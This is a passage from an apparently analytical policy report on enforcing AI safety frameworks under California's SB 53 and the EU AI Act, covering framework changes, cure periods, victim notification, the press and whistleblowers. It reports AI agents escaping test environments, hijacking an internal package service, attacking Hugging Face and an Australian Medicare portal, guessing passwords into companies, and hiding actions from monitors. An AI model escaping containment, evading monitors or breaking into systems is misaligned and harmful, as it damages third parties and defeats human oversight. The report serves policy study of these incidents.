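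The complaint has produced no public ruling. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the state did bring a case, OpenAI's note might help show that the company had described its compliance in good faith. The note would be a weaker defense against the charge that the company had not followed its framework.

### The developer as judge of its own promise

Without a ruling, OpenAI's interpretation stood. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company cited the same advisory group to support its view that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model is released. A court could do so afterwards, but only if the Attorney General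 sued.

In July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asked where these same safeguards were. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated independently for days, which seems to meet the autonomy condition that OpenAI had relied on in February. The attack suggests that OpenAI's narrower reading could have postponed the safeguards for only a few months, although it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, since the models involved were newer.

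The attack also raised a more serious question. OpenAI's framework has a higher level, "Critical", at which the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach this level in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

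Calvin and Johnston thought the models appeared to have reached the Critical standard, but Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough to satisfy the words "of all severity levels". That objection doesn't apply to the second route, but OpenAI could still dispute whether the attack was new or the target well defended. Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the standard, and a spokesperson did not answer directly.

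Read literally, even the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be good enough, even if it hasn't put them in place, and OpenAI decides what those safeguards are. But the framework says elsewhere that models at this level require safeguards during development, which suggests that the company must also put them in place.

In August, OpenAI cited the Critical threshold as one reason for strengthening its controls. It had temporarily slowed its work, pausing one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned training run of that kind and was preparing another version of the framework. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had slowed down, but could not easily tell whether its framework required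 the slowdown or the company had chosen it voluntarily.

Other developers have also interpreted their promises in their own favor. Gallagher reports that xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This happened in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

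Google had promised to run new evaluations for updates with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini models. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations covered the update, then said that it had run additional ones. Gallagher suspects that the update used an entirely new model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, but users had no way to check this.

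### Changing the promise

A developer can also change a promise it no longer wants to keep, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but changes do not need state approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The 30 days start when the change is made, so a company could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification almost a month later.

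If OpenAI had added its autonomy condition to the framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. Calvin criticized the company for neither following its plan nor updating it first. The law thus treats the same conduct very differently depending on when the company changes the wording of its framework.

The duty to publish changes is still useful, because developers don't always draw attention to them. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in 2025 the company dropped a commitment to test versions of its models that had been fine-tuned for misuse, and did not highlight this among the changes. It also replaced a promise of independent audits with outside review for releases that OpenAI thought warranted it. Under SB 53, a developer would have to publicly justify any material change to its legal framework, and critics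 could at least examine that justification.

Anthropic made a more prominent change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause development if a model reached certain capabilities and the matching safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

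Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher quotes his view that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if finding a dangerous capability would stop the company's work while rivals continued, its staff would have a strong reason to conclude that the capability was absent. This resembles the factory that gains by not investigating its own pollution, except that the developer does investigate and has a reason to read the results favourably.

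Anthropic explained the change publicly, though SB 53 may not have required it to justify the change. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. She says the pause commitment was in the voluntary policy, which the law didn't cover.

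A ban on weakening a framework, the obvious remedy, would lead developers to make fewer promises. Suppose a company sees a one-in-four chance that a promised pause will someday cost it $2 billion. If it can never withdraw the promise, the expected cost is $500 million, and its lawyers will probably advise leaving the promise out. A company that can withdraw with an explanation may make the promise and keep it whenever the cost is bearable. Anthropic's two documents fit this argument, since the one the state could enforce contained the weaker commitments.

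However, a promise that a company can drop when it becomes burdensome may fail when it is most needed. A commitment to pause matters most when rivals are moving quickly, and their speed was Kaplan's reason for abandoning it. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Legislators could compromise by letting developers weaken their frameworks only after a notice period. Any model already in testing would stay under the old text. Developers could then still correct a bad rule, but could not weaken one for a model they were about to release. Changes that strengthened a framework could take effect immediately.

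Another approach is to set a minimum standard that no company controls. The European Commission's chapter does this in general terms by requiring frameworks to stay "at least state-of-the-art". Its glossary distinguishes this from best practice, which means whatever developers generally accept. In principle, the standard should not fall just because all companies weaken their frameworks together. However, the AI Office would have to decide what the state of the art is and defend that judgement against companies that know more about the technology.

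Gallagher would go further and have an expert body write the standards under a regulator's supervision, much as an independent board writes American accounting rules. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53 is right not to be prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical details, but she doesn't think the companies should either.

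### Evidence from "comply or explain"

British company law provides an earlier test of whether a duty to explain produces useful explanations. Since the 1990s, listed companies have had to follow a corporate governance code, on matters such as independent directors, or explain why they have not. The approach relies on investors to read the explanations and object to bad ones.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the UK corporate governance code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations that gave investors little information about their circumstances. The rise may partly reflect better governance and partly reflect companies finding it easier to comply than to defend an exception.

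It is harder to say what makes explanations better. In 2012 the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, said a company should give the background, a clear reason for the departure, any steps to reduce the added risk and, if the departure is temporary, when it expects to comply. This list makes an empty explanation easier to recognise, but someone still has to read the explanation and press the company for a better one.

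A similar list would improve California's requirement for a justification. A developer could now try to meet that requirement with a sentence about the evolving science of AI safety. The law could require the developer to identify the promise it changed, the safeguard that replaced that promise and the models affected.

AI developers' explanations would still be harder to judge than those of British companies. The British code is the same for every listed company, so investors can see which rule a company has departed from and how others handle it, whereas each AI developer writes its own framework. Investors can also vote against directors whose explanations they don't accept. Most readers of an AI framework have no such power, and in Europe they may never see the explanation.

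## Restoring compliance by a deadline and repairing harm

A developer that has reported and explained a failure still has to fix it. None of the AI laws sets a deadline for it to comply with its safety framework again, so the developer mostly decides for itself when the repair is finished. OpenAI did this at least three times in 2026, and two of its repairs failed to prevent another escape. People outside the company affected by such failures have even less to rely on, as the Australian government found when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its health portals.

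### The steps and who can order them

A full restoration duty would have five steps. The developer stops the activity or contains the model, finds the cause, corrects it, proves that the correction works, and then resumes. A deadline suits the first step best, because staff can shut down a test within minutes, but nobody can predict how long it will take to find out why a model broke out of its test environment.

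| Step | European Union | US states |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or contain | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market | A court, if the Attorney General sues under general law |
| Find the cause | Signatories of the Code owe a root cause analysis; the Commission can demand documents | No duty in the AI statutes; investigators can use subpoenas |
| Correct | The Commission can request measures under Article 93 | A court order or a settlement |
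| Prove the correction | The AI Office can evaluate the model | Outside auditors in Illinois from 2028; elsewhere, whatever a court or settlement requires |
| Resume | No approval needed, unless a binding measure says otherwise | No approval needed, unless a court order or settlement says otherwise |

Article 93 of the EU AI Act grants the broadest of these powers. It lets the Commission request that a developer comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores any of these requests can be fined under Article 101.

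Article 93 does not mention the incident-reporting duty in Article 55. The Commission can fine a developer for hiding an incident, but it apparently needs an evaluation of the model before it can demand safety measures. Market withdrawal also does little about a model that only the developer's staff use. Article 93 sets no deadlines, so the Commission would have to choose one in each case.

The AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could be much faster than a contested order, and the developer knows best which repairs are practical. But someone has to check that the developer keeps its commitments. In a 2009 competition case, the Commission accepted a similar commitment from Microsoft to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers.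 Microsoft left the choice screen out of an update for 14 months, and about 15 million users never saw it. During that time, the company told the Commission that it was complying. The Commission fined it €561 million in 2013.

In the United States, the state AI statutes leave correction orders to the courts. California is seeking such orders against OpenAI under its older laws, and New York's Attorney General can ask a court to stop persistent illegality under a general statute. Federal officials depended on OpenAI's goodwill when the company delayed its Astra model in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration.

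### Cure periods

SB 53 contains no cure period, but California has tried one in privacy law. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020, originally gave a business 30 days to correct an alleged violation after the state notified it. A business that did so was not in violation of the law and owed no penalty.

In July 2021 Attorney General Rob Bonta reported that, in the first year of enforcement, three quarters of the businesses that received a notice came into compliance within 30 days. The rest were still within the 30 days or under investigation. One dating platform, for instance, had no link that let users refuse the sale of their data and added one after the state wrote to it.

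These are good results for a small enforcement team, but they cover only businesses that the state had caught. Many of the violations were also visible on the company's website, so officials could easily check whether the business had fixed them. It would be harder for them to confirm that an AI developer had corrected a skipped safety test.

Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, had called the right to cure a free pass and backed a bill in 2019 to remove it. The bill failed, but the following year voters approved Proposition 24, which ended the automatic right in state enforcement from January 2023. In 2022, while the right still applied, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case the state brought after the company failed to correct its violations within 30 days.

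To illustrate Becerra's objection, suppose an outside test costs a developer $2 million, and the state has a 10 percent chance of discovering that the developer skipped it. With a right to cure, the developer pays for the test only if caught, so skipping it costs $200,000 on average. Without that right, a $1 million penalty raises the average to $300,000. Both amounts are far below the $2 million price of the test, so a cure period would make little difference to American penalties that are already too small. It would matter far more in Europe, where a possible fine of $600 million would raise the average cost of skipping the test to about $60 million. A right to cure would remove nearly all of that cost.

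Some violations also can't be cured. A developer can publish a missing document, but it can't recall stolen weights or undo months in which staff used an untested model. Proposition 24 set a similar limit for data breaches. Consumers can sue over some breaches, and a business still has 30 days to cure a breach before they can claim fixed damages, but improving security afterwards does not count as a cure.

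Still, a right to cure can speed up repairs, because a company that expects no penalty has less reason to dispute whether it broke the law. It may also be more willing to show officials what went wrong. Proposition 24 kept some of this benefit by letting the state's new privacy agency decide whether to offer time to cure. The agency can consider whether the business meant to break the law and whether it began repairs before the agency contacted it.

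Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which bans certain harmful uses of AI, gives a company 60 days after the state's notice to cure a violation. The company must also document how it did so and change its internal policies to prevent a repeat. These requirements specify the proof that California's original law left vague, although the company still writes that proof itself.

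The EPA's Audit Policy starts its correction deadline at a better point than privacy-style cure periods, which let a company wait until the state catches it and still avoid the penalty. The Audit Policy requires firms to come forward first and gives them 60 days from the day they discover a violation to correct it. The firm must certify the correction in writing and take steps to remedy any harm to people or the environment. If it needs more than 60 days, it must tell the agency before the time runs out. An AI law could copy this rule, so that a developer with a difficult repair would have to explain the delay instead of declaring the work finished.

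### OpenAI's repairs in 2026

OpenAI's voluntary repairs in the summer and autumn of 2026 are the best evidence so far of how a restoration duty might work at a frontier developer, although no authority ordered the company to pause or repair anything during that period.

OpenAI made its first repair before the attack on Hugging Face. According to its August technical report, in late June agents in a hacking test took control of Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages to test environments. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

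On July 8 agents began to exploit a different flaw in the same service, which gave them internet access. By July 11 they were breaking into Hugging Face. The quick fix had closed one route out of the test environment but had not changed the models. OpenAI had trained some of those models while agents could use Artifactory to reach the internet and exchange messages. The managers responsible for incident response had not understood how important those messages were.

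Even stopping work with the models took OpenAI several days after it discovered the attack. The company halted the test on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. But on July 29 it found another copy still in use.

OpenAI also immediately paused many research tasks in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet, and then reviewed them one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, said that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was still on hold. The company would first use smaller runs to test its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". The delay was expensive, though OpenAI did not say how much it cost. Experts told Fortune, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training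 for two weeks* (2026), that investigating the attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing.

The largest run restarted on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that the company had by then put new safety and security requirements in place, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. It also reported that Astra respected restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol in internal tests. But it gave no minimum score for resuming training, so outsiders could not tell how much evidence of alignment had been enough.

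On September 20, about three weeks after the restart, an agent in training got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to the timeline from OpenAI's report, given in Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, monitoring detected the escape after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

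TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says in its headline that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI also found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and its monitors had underrated the severity of some of them. This shows that the new requirements had left a way out of the research environment, and that staff could not yet stop a run as quickly as the company intended. It doesn't show that the run restarted on August 28 was itself unsafe, since the September incident involved an internal research model.

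OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. It decided not to return the model involved to training and added two independent blocks, either of which should have been enough to prevent the escape. It also had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. It resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause.

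This time OpenAI described its standard more clearly. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This standard allows routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy to exploit but likely to trigger an alarm. It may be reasonable, because nobody can prove that a complex network has no flaws. But OpenAI chose the standard itself, judged that it had met it, and did not announce the result until October 23, three weeks after training resumed.

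Outside experts had reviewed some of the safeguards but did not approve either restart. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a review that ended on August 11. The researchers assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

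A fixed deadline for correction would probably not have prevented the September escape. If the Audit Policy's 60 days had run from July 20, they would have ended on September 18. OpenAI could have certified in good faith by then that it had corrected the problem, but the next agent escaped two days later. OpenAI was not slow to make repairs, because it wanted its models back in training. The July fix took two days without a legal deadline, and a deadline might have encouraged more fixes like it.

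Separate rules for stopping and resuming would have addressed these failures better. A duty to halt a test within an hour of a credible sign of escape might have ended the June activity before the service crashed, and would have cut the September run short by more than an hour. For resuming, the law could require evidence instead of setting a date. The developer would state its test in advance, and someone outside the company would check the result before training restarted. This could keep a safe model idle during the check, and with few qualified evaluators the wait could be long. A deadline for evaluators to respond would shorten it.

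In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model trains). This pause was narrower than OpenAI's second one, which covered training of its most capable models generally. A narrow pause disrupts less work, so a company may be more willing to begin one early, but it works only if the company has correctly identified which environments are dangerous. No law set the length of Anthropic's pause or required anyone outside the company to approve ending it.

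### Who has to tell the victims

A developer can do all of this without telling the people its models harmed. Most laws on cyber incidents put the duty to notify on the organisation that suffered the attack. HSF Kramer explains that under European and British data-protection law, an organisation that controls personal data must tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. If the risk to individuals is high, it must tell them too. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and health, requires providers to submit an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

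These deadlines begin only when the victim learns of the attack. Hugging Face knew about its attack, but the organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had noticed nothing, so their deadlines had not begun. In such cases only the developer can start the process, and the AI laws do not require it to contact the victim.

OpenAI contacted many affected organisations anyway. At the end of July it said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and that it would notify the services' owners. By late September it had notified dozens of organisations about agents that had evaded security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and by October 23 the number had passed 100. Some agents had used leaked passwords, and others had got around paywalls. The total grew partly because of the length of the review, which OpenAI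 expected to take several months.

### What victims can claim

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a victim has to claim against the people or organisations responsible for it. HSF Kramer thinks ordinary negligence law can handle such claims. The victim would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. It is less certain whether courts would hold a developer automatically liable for its agent's acts, as they hold employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

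Even a strong negligence claim may recover little, because many courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and an organisation's main losses after an intrusion are often staff time, outside investigators and new security measures. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims recover some of these costs if they exceed $5,000, but it generally requires intentional access, and a developer whose agent escaped from a test can argue that nobody at the company intended it to enter anyone's system. The British Computer Misuse Act raises the same problem in criminal cases, since its basic offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised.

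New European product-liability rules will help some victims of AI products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product and do not require proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim, so the rules would not help a company like Hugging Face. A model that its developer never released is also unlikely to count as a product on the market. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems.

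Getting evidence may be the hardest part of any claim. Victims can see what an intruder did from their own logs, but the developer holds the records of the agent's instructions, which safeguards were off, and who saw the warnings. HSF Kramer expects disputes to depend on those records. If the law required developers to preserve them and give victims the relevant parts, victims' existing rights would be more useful, even without a new right to sue.

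### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the blocks and retrieved public and non-public files on June 18 in the United States, which was early on June 19 in Canberra.

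The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during its review of past activity, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI notified Australia 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" and what the model had done with it, and offered a briefing.

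Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not see the email until the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, but the news took nine days from the email to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. The government therefore caused part of the delay, though a call to a senior security official would have been harder to miss. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, after speaking to Sam Altman. He complained about both the wait and the way OpenAI had given notice, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

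Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government closed the portal and moved its data to a more secure system. In early October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

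OpenAI does not appear to have missed any legal deadline, despite the complaints about lateness. Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to give notice of a breach of personal information it holds if serious harm is likely. The agent apparently reached no personal information, and Services Australia, not OpenAI, held the data. Australia's critical-infrastructure law likewise places its reporting duties on those responsible for the infrastructure, not on whoever broke in.

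The AI laws would not have helped either. The breach does not appear to meet California's definition of a reportable incident, and any report under the Californian or European rules would have gone to officials there, not to Australia.

If a 72-hour rule had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by August 15, almost four weeks earlier than it did. During those weeks the flaw remained in a government website, where an attacker could have found it. A duty to notify affected organisations could require the developer to contact a named security official, say what its model accessed and whether the flaw is still open, and keep the logs. But as with Anthropic's incidents, the deadline would not have started before the company searched its records. The Australian government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

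## The press and the employees who inform it

In September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google whether its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test, and Google confirmed that it had. Google had known since late July. None of the AI laws would have required it to tell the public, because even mandatory incident reports go to officials in confidence.

Journalists can strengthen a reporting duty in three ways. They may uncover an incident that a company has kept quiet, which raises the chance that hidden incidents are detected. Their coverage can drive away customers and recruits and erode political goodwill, which may hurt the company far more than a $1 million fine. They can also show the public what officials did with the information they received. For example, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident.

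Publicity can also discourage reporting if journalists treat a company that confesses as harshly as one that hid the same incident.

### Google's three break-ins

The break-ins happened in May, during tests run by Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, which relays the Journal's report, in one test Gemini had to retrieve information from an invented organisation that shared its name with a real company. Someone had left the supposedly isolated test system connected to the internet, and Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected network. In two other tests it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter two more companies' systems. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration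 by Google's testing partner.

Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face became public. When Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, it said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities. Irregular said in a statement, quoted in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, that "affected entities were contacted as part of the investigation".

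So the victims and some officials apparently knew before the public did, but this is based on statements by Google and Irregular. The press accounts don't date the notices, name the federal agencies or quote any of the three companies, so outsiders can't tell whether Google warned the victims within days or only shortly before the Journal's report.

Google said it had not disclosed the incidents because they caused no damage, and compared them to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws in an organisation's systems and report them to it. The comparison is weak because the organisation invites those researchers and sets the rules, and nothing suggests that these three companies had invited anyone.

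Anthropic faced a similar choice the same week and published its account on July 30, without waiting for a journalist to ask. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* says Irregular was also involved in the incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. After those disclosures, any reporter could reasonably ask whether Irregular's other clients had similar problems. The press accounts don't reveal how the Journal learned of Google's incident.

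### What happens when the reporters leave

The best quantitative evidence on the press and corporate misconduct comes from American towns that lost their newspapers. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (*When the local newspaper leaves town*, 2022) studied violations of federal law at factories, shops and other facilities owned by listed companies. In their sample, 33 daily newspapers closed between 2003 and 2015, affecting 1,357 facilities in 49 counties. They compared each facility's record in the three years before and after a closure with the records of facilities elsewhere. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent.

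Heese and colleagues found that misconduct rose after newspaper closures mainly in counties that had only one newspaper, and mainly at facilities of large or heavily covered companies. If a failing local economy had caused both the closures and the misconduct, facilities of less visible companies should have been affected too. They also found that misconduct rose after closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers but had no obvious effect on factory safety.

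The two percentages are hard to interpret because the study used the logarithm of one plus each value. A facility that goes from no violations in a year to one, with the median penalty of about $15,000, raises the violation measure by 0.69 and the penalty measure by 9.6. Catching about 1.5 more facilities in every hundred each year would be enough to produce both results, even if the typical violation became no more serious. The average facility had 0.16 violations a year, so that would be an increase of roughly 9 percent. The effect on the number of violations may therefore be larger than 1.1 percent, and the 15.2 percent need not mean that companies committed worse offences.

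The data also cover only violations that authorities caught and penalised. If officials relied partly on newspapers for leads, they would have missed more violations after a closure, and the true increase would be larger than the recorded one.

Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, studied whether press coverage makes companies reverse abuses they have already committed. Between 1999 and 2002, an investment fund called Hermitage lobbied British and American newspapers to write about Russian companies that mistreated their shareholders. The worst abuses attract more coverage and also more pressure of other kinds, so the effect of coverage is hard to isolate. The researchers therefore used Hermitage's shareholdings at the start of the period, since the fund had more reason to promote stories about companies in which it already held shares. In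 a summary of the study, Zingales says that one more article in the *Financial Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* raised by five percentage points the chance that a company would reverse an abuse.

Press coverage worked only when the conduct broke widely accepted norms. This may help explain why a 2008 study by Core and others, cited by Heese and colleagues, found that companies did not change executives' pay in response to coverage. People disagree more about how much executives should earn than about whether it is wrong to cheat shareholders.

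Nearly everyone agrees that breaking into another company's computers is wrong, so journalists can put real pressure on a developer whose model does it. They have less power when a developer's breach of its framework takes a long time to explain. Fortune covered the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but readers had to follow an argument about the columns of a table to see what OpenAI might have done wrong, and the company kept to its interpretation.

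### A model of the press as regulator

Nobody has measured how press coverage affects AI developers' safety work. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues model it as a game with four kinds of player. Developers choose whether to build safely, which costs more. Regulators choose whether to pay for effective enforcement. Commentators, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders, choose whether to investigate or guess. Users either follow the commentators' advice on whether to adopt a product or never adopt it. Over time, players tend to copy others in the same role who are doing better.

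In the main examples, a developer gains 4 when users adopt its product, safety costs 0.5, and a regulator that catches an unsafe developer fines it 1.5. Commentators who don't investigate are wrong half the time. With users who follow the commentators' advice, the developer's average payoffs are:

| | Builds safely | Builds unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Commentators investigate the developer | 3.5 | 0 |
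| Commentators guess, regulator enforces | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Commentators guess, regulator does not enforce | 1.5 | 2 |

When commentators investigate, developers benefit from building safely even without a regulator, because users avoid products exposed as unsafe. Developers need the threat of a fine to give them a reason to do so if commentators only guess.

Commentators will investigate only if it is worth their while. Let c be the cost of an investigation, e the chance that a guess is wrong, b the reputation a commentator gains from being right, and w the reputation lost by being wrong. If all users follow the advice, investigating pays when

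c < e(b + w).

If guesses are wrong half the time and an investigation costs 0.5, the sum of b and w must exceed 1. If it costs 5, their sum must exceed 10, which is more than twice what the developer gains when its product is adopted. Balabanova and colleagues therefore recommend making developers and regulators more transparent. Published test results and incident summaries would make an investigation cheaper.

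The model also predicts that regulators will stop enforcing once commentators reliably expose unsafe developers, because enforcement costs money and the press is already doing the work. When commentators investigate the regulators instead, safe development can last only if regulators gain more from users adopting AI than they spend on enforcement, and the fine exceeds the cost of safety. American fines may be too low to meet the second condition, because a test can cost more than the penalty for skipping it. If unsafe AI does users more harm than good, the game can settle into a state where nobody investigates, enforces, builds safely or adopts the technology.

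Balabanova and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles in one-round games. The models playing commentators investigated when the reputational reward was high, and those playing regulators mostly did not enforce. This shows how the two models responded to a list of payoffs, but it is weak evidence of how editors or officials would behave.

The game shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they fit AI. Investigators in the game always learn the truth, whereas a real reporter can spend months on a story and find nothing. Users in the game punish an unsafe developer by refusing its product, but an unreleased model has no users. If an internal model escapes, its developer may lose some customers for its other products, though probably far fewer than if those products were at fault. The game's numbers are also invented, so it can't be used to predict how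 many reporters would be enough.

### Why employees matter most

Reporters can rarely see inside a laboratory, so they depend on insiders. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) tried to identify who exposed frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. An October 2009 manuscript of the study covers 216 cases. The researchers read about 800 articles on each case to find who had started the chain of events that exposed it. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, the media 13 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main market regulator, only 7 percent. When the researchers weighted cases by fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 percent.

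Employees probably played a larger role than the study's count shows. The study credited a newspaper with the discovery when its article named no source, but an employee may have secretly tipped off the reporter. The researchers acknowledge that this could lead them to underestimate employees' role. The 216 cases were allegations that mostly ended in settlements, and they exclude frauds that nobody exposed.

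Journalists who exposed a fraud were more likely to find a better job than colleagues at the same publication. Employees concealed their identities in 45 percent of the cases they exposed. In 82 percent of the cases where an employee was named, that person alleged being fired, forced out or given significantly different responsibilities. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, had any effect.

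Financial rewards seemed to work better. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, where companies do a lot of business with the government, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for other features of the industries. Successful whistleblowers in the sample received $46.7 million on average.

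California would have trouble matching this with SB 53's penalties. A 30 percent share of the maximum $1 million fine would be $300,000, which may not persuade someone to risk a well-paid career and valuable shares. A share of a European fine could be much larger, but the AI Act does not provide for such rewards.

### Whom the law protects

An employee who wants to expose a failure at an AI developer is usually safer going to an official than to a reporter.

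SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a violation of SB 53. They are also protected if they report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company and monthly updates on their reports.

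This partly makes up for the lack of a duty to report framework breaches, because the law would protect a member of the safety staff who told the state about the skipped biologists' test. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct to officials or superiors. That law would probably not help a programmer worried about something dangerous but legal.

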